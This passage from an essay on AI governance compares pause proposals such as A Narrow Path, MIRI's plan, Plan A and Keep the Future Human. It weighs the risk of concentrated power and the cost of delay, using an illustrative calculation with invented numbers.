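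The plans try to limit this power in different ways. *A Narrow Path* gives monitoring and research to separate bodies. MIRI gives the two strongest countries a veto and tries to keep inspectors away from home computers. One principle of *Plan A*, as 80,000 Hours describes it, is to let several companies in several countries reach similar capability. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre accepts that concentration of power is a real concern and asks whether people can reduce it without weakening safety.

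They probably cannot do so entirely. If more companies have powerful AI, no single one can dominate, but there are more places where something can go wrong. A veto stops an international body from dictating to the United States or China, but also from enforcing the rules against them. An exempt laboratory is the hardest case, because whoever controls it has both the most advanced AI and a legal monopoly. A plan without such a laboratory therefore carries less of this risk while its halt lasts, though it may lose some research.

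Finally, even if nobody abuses a delay, people will die during it of diseases that better AI might have cured. According to Astral Codex Ten, which also counts the other dangers that continue during a halt, people could wait for decades but not centuries. An example with invented numbers gives a similar answer. Suppose superintelligence built today would carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, research halves this risk every five years, and a safe superintelligence would remove other catastrophic risks of 0.1 per cent a year. The total risk would then be lowest after a wait of about 20 years.

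The first year of waiting then cuts the risk from AI by about 1.3 percentage points and adds 0.1 points of risk from other causes. After about 18 years, another year of waiting adds more risk than it removes. If research needs 20 years to halve the risk, that point comes after about 35 years. If research does not reduce the risk at all, waiting has no benefit by this measure, and people have to choose between accepting the 10 per cent risk and never building superintelligence.
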